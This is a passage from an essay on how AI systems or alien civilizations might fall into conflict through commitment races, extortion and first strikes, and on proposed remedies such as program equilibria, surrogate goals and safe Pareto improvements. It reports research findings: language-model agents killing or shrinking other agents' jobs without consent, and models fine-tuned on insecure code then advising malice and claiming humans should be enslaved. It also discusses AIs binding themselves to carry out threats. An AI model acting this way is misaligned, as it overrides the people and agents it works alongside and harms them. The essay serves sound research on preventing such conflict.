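The ability to make binding commitments would solve many of these problems, but it creates a new one. In Clifton's version of the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. Suppose they choose at the same moment and each drives on with probability *q*. Swerving is worth −*q* on average, and driving on is worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.1, so in this equilibrium each driver drives on 10% of the time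 and 1% of encounters end in a crash.

In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel gains an advantage, because the other driver then has to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do it first, but if both do it before seeing the other's move, they are certain to crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI systems could fall into the same trap when making demands. They would be better off collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing early, when it knows least. "Early" here refers to how little each has learned about the other, rather than to the date, so two civilizations that had never heard of each other could already be in a race if each was reasoning about what neighbours might do.

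Distance makes unseen commitments more likely. If A and B are 2.5 million light years apart and A commits today, it cannot know about any commitment B has made in the past 2.5 million years, and B won't learn of A's for another 2.5 million years. On Earth, the equivalent delay is a fraction of a second. If one side could visibly commit first, nobody would crash, but the long delay means that both sides are again effectively moving at once. With Clifton's payoffs, rational players in the mixed equilibrium would crash in 1% of encounters instead of none. Overconfident players would crash more often, since committing looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other side has also committed.

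Delay also gives civilizations less reason to commit. As Clifton says of transparency in general, a commitment is less useful if the other side can't see it. A distant AI might also find it hard to prove that it had bound itself. But an early commitment can still help if news of it arrives before the two sides meet, as it normally would when colonizers travel more slowly than light. On balance, delay probably increases the danger, but nobody can estimate by how much without knowing how well such civilizations could verify each other's commitments.

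Worse crashes should at least be rarer. If each side loses *K* in a crash instead of 10, each dares with probability 1/*K*, and the crash rate is 1/*K*<sup>2</sup>. A crash in which each side lost 1,000 would happen once in a million encounters. This is reassuring only if the players themselves bear the harm, because suffering that neither side minds would not make them more careful.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could escape a commitment race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in this proposal and now thinks only that it might stop slightly overlapping demands from escalating into disaster.

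### Threats that somebody carries out

Extortion can cause suffering without any war. Suppose a civilization demands 10 units of value from a target and threatens otherwise to do 50 units of harm, at a loss of 1 unit to itself. If the target refuses with probability *r* and the civilization carries out its threat after every refusal, its average gain is 10(1 − *r*) − *r*, which is positive as long as *r* is below about 91%. Even if nine targets in ten refuse, the civilization gains an average of 0.1 units per threat and does an average of 45 units of harm.

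Clifton regards carrying out a threat as wasteful in the same way as war. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 1 by following through and gains nothing, so it has a reason to do so only if it has bound itself in advance or wants to protect a reputation. But the target can have reason to give in without being sure that the threat is real. If it stands to lose 50, giving up 10 is the smaller expected loss whenever the chance that the threatener will follow through is above 20%.

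Strong defences do not remove this danger, because the threatener can do the harm in its own territory and only has to send the target a message and some evidence. Distance would make it hard to collect resources from the target. The threatener could still demand that the target stay out of certain galaxies, but it might wait millions of years to learn whether the target had complied.

The usual reply is that a target should never give in. If it never does (*r* is 1), a threatener loses 1 on every threat and gains nothing, so one that knows this has no reason to make threats. Fearon describes small nations, such as Finland, fighting wars they were likely to lose in order to show that they were hard to subjugate.

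Refusal protects the target only if the threatener learns of it before making its own commitment. It also has to be very reliable when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. If the threatener lost 0.01 instead of 1, it would gain from making threats unless targets refused more than 99.9% of the time, and an AI with a whole galaxy at its disposal might need only a tiny fraction of its resources to create suffering. Refusal would not deter a threatener that wanted to cause the harm anyway. A target also cannot rely on reputation if it has few neighbours and news takes millions of years to reach them.

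Two civilizations that both refuse to give in may also disagree about what counts as a threat. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but have different rules for a fair split. One uses the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Each makes a request that is fair by its own rule but that the other sees as bullying, and when they meet years later they are locked into all-out war. Kokotajlo does not say this outcome is likely, and grants that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. But people can't edit their own code to make themselves keep a terrible promise, as an AI might. Refusing to give in is therefore not a complete answer to threats, and some researchers have looked for others, such as surrogate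 goals, harmless goals that an agent adopts to draw threats away from what it really cares about.

### A simulation of first strikes

Of these arguments, the one about fear of a first strike has been tested most directly. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated encounters between extraterrestrial civilizations. In a Hobbesian trap, each side may attack because it fears that the other will.

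The simulation places two civilizations at random points on a square. Each has a technology level that rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 towards 1, and the higher the level, the farther it can see and strike. A civilization above about 0.96 can reach the whole square. At each step, one civilization, chosen at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilization within reach always succeeds, and the victim loses 1 point and starts its development over. Kuusela and Roy varied the attacker's reward from −0.2 to 0.1, mainly to represent its morality. "Selfish" civilizations lose nothing by attacking, while "weakly universalist" ones lose 0.1 each time.

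In runs of 100 steps, attacks were rare when they had a cost and made up about half of all actions when they brought a reward. When they were free, they made up about a quarter of actions in runs of 200 steps. Kuusela and Roy conclude that selfish civilizations always produce a warlike universe. But many of the free attacks seem to reflect indifference. The weaker side was usually so weak that the stronger side, with its limited ability to plan ahead, did not see it as a threat. The stronger side therefore had no reason to prefer attack or peace, and it attacked on about half its turns. Even a slight preference for peace might have prevented most of these attacks.

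In other experiments, the stronger civilization feared that the weaker one might soon overtake it. A selfish civilization in this position always struck first. When both sides were weakly universalist and knew it, a stronger civilization that assumed its rival acted at random was more likely to attack the more certain it was of being overtaken. One that treated its rival as a reasoning agent never attacked, because it saw that the rival would gain nothing by attacking it later.

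Kuusela and Roy then made each side think there was a 50% chance that the other was selfish. Both were weakly universalist, but the stronger one now struck first in up to 23% of trials when it was fairly sure that the other would overtake it. The margin of error is nearly 25 percentage points, so the experiment shows that benign civilizations can fall into the trap but gives little indication of how often. The weaker side, which had almost never hidden before, now hid in 31% to 50% of trials.

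These results depend on several strong assumptions:

- There are only two civilizations, both are rational, and each knows where the other is.
- Attacks and observations take effect instantly, whatever the distance.
- A successful attack completely destroys the victim's power.
- The two sides cannot communicate, so they cannot negotiate.

The last assumption excludes every settlement in Fearon's range before the simulation begins. Kuusela and Roy admit that a simple message such as "I am not a threat" might get through. They also cite Janne Korhonen's argument that uncertainty would deter attackers, because the target might have grown stronger by the time the weapons arrived, survivors might take revenge, and other civilizations might notice. The first worry cannot arise in the simulation, because its attacks are instant. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to war between galaxies, though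 a somewhat better one to conflict between young civilizations around neighbouring stars. It also measures only attacks, not suffering.

### Torres, Ćirković and Hobbes in space

Torres uses a similar fear to argue against settling space, though the argument concerns humanity's descendants, not aliens. As Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs it, peace in space would require a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for a power strong enough to keep order, and nobody could build one on that scale. Colonies would evolve into separate species that think differently, live too far apart to share institutions, and have weapons too destructive for deterrence to be reliable. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that colonization could make human extinction more likely.

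Fearon's work reveals a gap in Torres's argument. The lack of a ruler does not by itself explain war, because two parties without one still have settlements that both prefer to fighting. Torres needs to show why the colonies would fail to reach such a settlement. This may be possible, since differences between species might make strength and intentions harder to judge, and powerful weapons might reward a first strike. Distance is less clearly a cause of war. Philosophical Disquisitions asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing if the two share no resources.

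In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, which civilizations of digital minds would leave behind. But none of the games above requires aggressive instincts. A and B fight because of what they cannot verify or promise, and two peaceful paperclip-making AIs could face the same problems. Ćirković allows that differing goals and ideologies might still cause conflict, but thinks it is up to Torres to show that they would lead to war.

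Ćirković is more persuasive about logistics. Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons are not a serious worry, because scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, the energy in the matter of more than 3,000 Suns. Signals take only minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades between nearby stars, which Ćirković compares to the delays that ancient empires managed. Plunder would also make little sense, because defenders could destroy whatever the invaders came for, and because billions of undefended stars would remain elsewhere. The second reason holds only while there is still empty space, and in the model of Hanson and colleagues, civilizations meet because they have filled the space between them.

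Ćirković adds that Torres's argument defeats itself if aliens exist, since humanity would be an easy target for any hostile colonizer if it stayed on Earth. The two also disagree about suffering that could occur without war. Torres expects that someone in a colonized universe would simulate billions of minds in agony. Ćirković objects that Torres ignores the good that such simulations could also contain, and claims that it would outweigh the bad even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. This claim is false for strongly downside-focused views, which do not accept happiness in one simulation as compensation for agony in another.

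## Research proposed to prevent such conflict, and what has been tested

Almost all the research on preventing these conflicts concerns AI systems built on Earth. It is relevant to meetings between civilizations only if, as Cook assumed, the habits of early AIs persist in whatever later expands from Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements describes one way this could happen. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills every human, the AI could never adopt a new goal that would protect it from threats, even if it saw the advantage.

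Such habits would have to survive for hundreds of millions of years, in systems with plenty of time to study bargaining on their own. The Center thinks that advanced AIs will probably find the best methods without help, and wants to make this more likely. A bigger weakness is that people on Earth can design the systems on only one side of the meeting. The proposals below differ greatly in how much they depend on the other side.

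### Programs that read each other

Clifton's agenda emphasizes AIs that can inspect each other's code. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player loses 1 less by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 2 each.

Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In one equilibrium that Tennenholtz found in 2004, each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each loses only 1. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and loses at least 2.

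This works without a court, but the programs must match exactly, and two civilizations with separate histories would be unlikely to write the same code by chance. Clifton also points out a "credibility gap" between a program and the machine it supposedly runs, since a robot could show code that cooperates and then act differently. Clifton suggests physical zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party confirm a fact about an object without learning anything else about it. But these proofs require someone to be near the object. A civilization 2.5 million light years away would have only a transmitted copy of some code and could not check what controls the weapons.

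### Agreeing on a procedure

A second group of proposals in the agenda would make commitments less rigid. An agent could vow to carry out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular split of the prize, rather than whenever it refuses to give up the whole prize. Both sides gain if the split gives each more than it would expect from a game of Chicken. Many splits usually meet this condition, so the agents also need a shared rule for choosing one. Clifton admits that the scheme fails if they use different rules or estimate the payoffs slightly differently, and suggests committing to a longer process of offers and counteroffers instead.

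Clifton cites a result by Fey and Ramsay that, when each side's strength is secret, a procedure can guarantee peace only if war would do so much damage that one settlement could satisfy the strongest version of each side. Suppose two civilizations dispute a region worth 100, and either might be strong enough to expect a 70% chance of winning. If war would do 20 worth of damage to each, a strong side expects 50 from fighting, and an even split just satisfies both. If the damage would be only 10, each might hold out for 60, and no split can guarantee peace. The result assumes that both sides know how much damage war would do and start from the same beliefs about how strong each is likely to be, but civilizations that had never met would have little basis for either.

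### One power or several

Clifton starts from the idea that a world with one dominant AI is safer from conflict than a world with several, at least once that AI is dominant. He doubts it is that simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest. The struggle for dominance might itself cause a war, for the reasons Powell gives. A single AI's dominance on Earth also would not remove a rival in another galaxy, although a united civilization could at least make promises on behalf of all its members.

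*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a much smaller version of this question. It compared one AI agent serving several people with teams in which each person had a separate agent, using up to five recent language models in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments.

With the computing budget, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a single coordinator. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 32%, 12% and 2% in the same three setups. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did.

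But much of the damage came from inaction. When Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of urgent patients when the agents could not message one another directly, and with about 70% when they could. When every agent received clear instructions, teams that could message succeeded with 95%, compared with 84% for the single coordinator.

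So several agents can do as well as one if they are told what to do. But the experimenters wrote the instructions for the whole team, which nobody could do for two civilizations. The agents also made no threats and always had useful compromises available, so the results are better evidence that groups of AIs waste opportunities than that they fight.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave 50 GPT agents a choice of roads and a routing tip. When they added a warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The agents made the same mistake because they reasoned alike, so this failure should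 be less common between minds with separate origins.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals need less cooperation from the other side than most of these proposals. An agent with a surrogate goal treats threats against that goal as seriously as threats against what it really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent that comes to hate the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter can then threaten to make such a sphere instead of threatening to kill someone.

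The extorter in the earlier example demands 10, threatens 50 units of harm and loses 1 if it carries out the threat. If the target refuses 30% of the time and has no surrogate goal, the expected harm is 0.3 × 50 = 15, and the extorter's expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7. If the extorter threatens the surrogate goal instead, its expected gain is still 6.7, but the expected harm is zero. The target still gives up 7 on average, so a surrogate goal makes carried-out threats harmless but doesn't make extortion less rewarding.

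This requires the target to concede exactly as often as before. If it refused half of all threats against the surrogate, the extorter would gain only 4.5 and would go back to threatening real harm. If it refused only a tenth, the extorter would gain 8.9, and threats would become more attractive. Making the surrogate slightly easier to threaten than the real goal gives the extorter a reason to switch. Baumann warns against going far in either direction, since a surrogate that hurts extorters might lead them to punish its adoption by harming the original goal.

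The surrogate should also be rare enough not to distract the agent from its ordinary business, and unrelated enough to the original goal that one act cannot harm both. Baumann prefers a surrogate without an upper limit, such as one that gets worse as the sphere gets bigger. An extorter who wanted more leverage could then threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Extorters know things about their own costs that targets don't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this by letting the extorter's payoffs from carrying out threats against the surrogate goal and the original goal vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the surrogate is no easier to threaten on average, the extorter chooses it half the time. Making it easier by 2 units raises this to 92%, but the target's expected loss of bargaining power becomes more than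 three and a half times as large. The trade-off is milder if the costs of the two threats rise and fall together, because a small concession is then enough to make the extorter choose the surrogate. Civilizations might be able to arrange this, since an extorter planning to run suffering minds on its own computers could instead threaten to use those computers for meaningless calculations, at about the same cost.

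It is harder to convince others that an agent has a surrogate goal. Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually infer what an agent values from what it does, but a good surrogate goal has almost no effect on what the agent does. An agent with the surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres could prove its sincerity by wasting resources on preventing them, or it could let others inspect its design. Distant observers would see mainly its behaviour, millions of years late. An agent that already has the surrogate goal also has a motive to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. The news must reach potential extorters before they commit themselves to threats of real harm.

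The problem grows when many agents are involved. If a family shares the goal of keeping Alice alive but its members choose different surrogates, an extorter may prefer to threaten Alice, because this puts pressure on all of them at once. Several compassionate civilizations would have the same difficulty if each chose its own surrogate for suffering. Baumann thinks agents that share a goal would need to share a surrogate for it, and he sees no obvious way to coordinate the choice.

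### A test in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same sum of its own money instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often to both threats.

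Explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Further training on examples worked best, and a three-step method came close. The model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary one, and finally answers the rewritten version in a new conversation that does not mention surrogates. The last step keeps the model from refusing on the grounds that burned money hurts nobody.

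The researchers also checked whether either method changed how the models treated burning money when nobody was making a threat. On 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the further training. Neither method noticeably reduced scores on general tests of ability.

These results show that a model can meet the condition of conceding equally often, at least in short written scenarios with two possible answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their ordinary reactions were odd enough that the researchers had to adjust the prompts. Some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Because the experiment had no real extorter, it could not show whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate and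 threaten it instead, which is the more doubtful condition for civilizations.

Like the experiments with teams, this experiment used models trained on human writing and run by people who controlled the setting. None of these experiments involved alien agents, delays of millions of years or parties with no common authority over them.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. The parties therefore don't have to agree on what would have happened or on what is fair.

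*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. If both drivers dare, each loses 9. If one dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. Swerving is always better for the second driver than conceding, so the option to concede would normally not matter. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6.

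The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what they actually do. If the slips differ, the second driver concedes, and a payment leaves the one who wrote "dare" with 5 and the other with 3. If both wrote "swerve", each gets 4. If both wrote "dare", a lottery can make them actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise give each of them 3, for an average of −2 each.

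Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so the drivers have the same incentives to dare or swerve as before. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each still dares one time in six, but the average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8. Removing the crash entirely would make daring less frightening, which would change how the drivers play and might leave one of them worse off than before.

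The extra 2 units are essential because, without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total, and payments between the drivers cannot produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The drivers never actually crash, but if both slips read "dare", they give the outsider the 24 units they saved by not crashing. The outsider pays them in advance for the chance of receiving those units. Two civilizations might have no outsider to make this deal with.

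Sauerberg and Oesterheld also looked for safe improvements in random two-player games, testing 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made such improvements much more common and larger, but also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use. The two sides can therefore face the original bargaining problem again, this time over which improvement to choose. They must also still be able to bind themselves to the result without an enforcer.

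DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé have shown that programs able to read each other can partly avoid the dispute. Suppose A demands half of something, and B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each keeps its demand but adds that, if the demands conflict and the other has made a similar offer, they will fight without the device. Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each prefers to renegotiate this way, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. Conceding everything could still be very bad for one of them, but much better than doomsday.

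In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that under all such schemes, agents may demand more because they expect clashes to be mild. An agent that would otherwise ask for 50% might insist on 60% because it expects a harmless fallback. If the other side then refuses the fallback, the scheme has made a real war more likely. The Center wants agents to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part, but has not settled what this requires. It is also unclear how a distant civilization could verify what an AI would have demanded in other circumstances.

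### Spite, and the programme since 2020

All these methods assume that the parties would rather avoid harm to themselves than inflict it on others. A spiteful agent counts another's loss as a gain. In the earlier example of a war between A and B over a region worth 100, both preferred peace at any split that gave A between 40 and 80. If each valued a unit lost by the other at half a unit of its own, that range would shrink to between about 53 and 67. If each valued it at a full unit, both would no longer prefer any split to war. But if only B were that spiteful, both would still prefer any split that gave A between 40 and 60. Removing spite from one side therefore helps even when nobody can change the other, so it is one of the more promising kinds of work to prepare for meetings with aliens.

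In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued that an AI that tries to do what its operators want might still get into a conflict they would hate by mistake, and that work to prevent conflict might help even if the AI does not obey. In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton asked how far developers could prevent spite in AIs that otherwise failed to do what people wanted.

Spite has since become central to the Center on Long-Term Risk's work. According to the Center's annual review, Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and one of his successors was Cook, who built the model of alien neighbours. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center moved most of its research effort to experiments with language models. The Center's *Research* now lists two main agendas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on the "personas" of language models, meaning bundles of traits that tend to appear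 together. Under the second, researchers look for the origins of spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. In 2026 the Center decided to narrow this agenda to malevolent personas.

One result from this work suggests that malice can appear without anyone intending it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models only to write insecure computer code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that humans should be enslaved, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases. This is a reason to check any mind that Earth might send out, though it isn't evidence about how evolution or alien engineers would shape one.

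The work on safe Pareto improvements is the main part of the 2020 agenda that continues. Other parts, such as the behaviour of people who supervise AIs and the balance of power between AI developers, are no longer among the Center's main agendas. Clifton had warned that research on credible commitment might make threats more effective. The current plans are similarly cautious and concentrate on clear mistakes, such as an AI making an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. The Center has begun testing models for such mistakes, but reports that a shortage of researchers is limiting the work.
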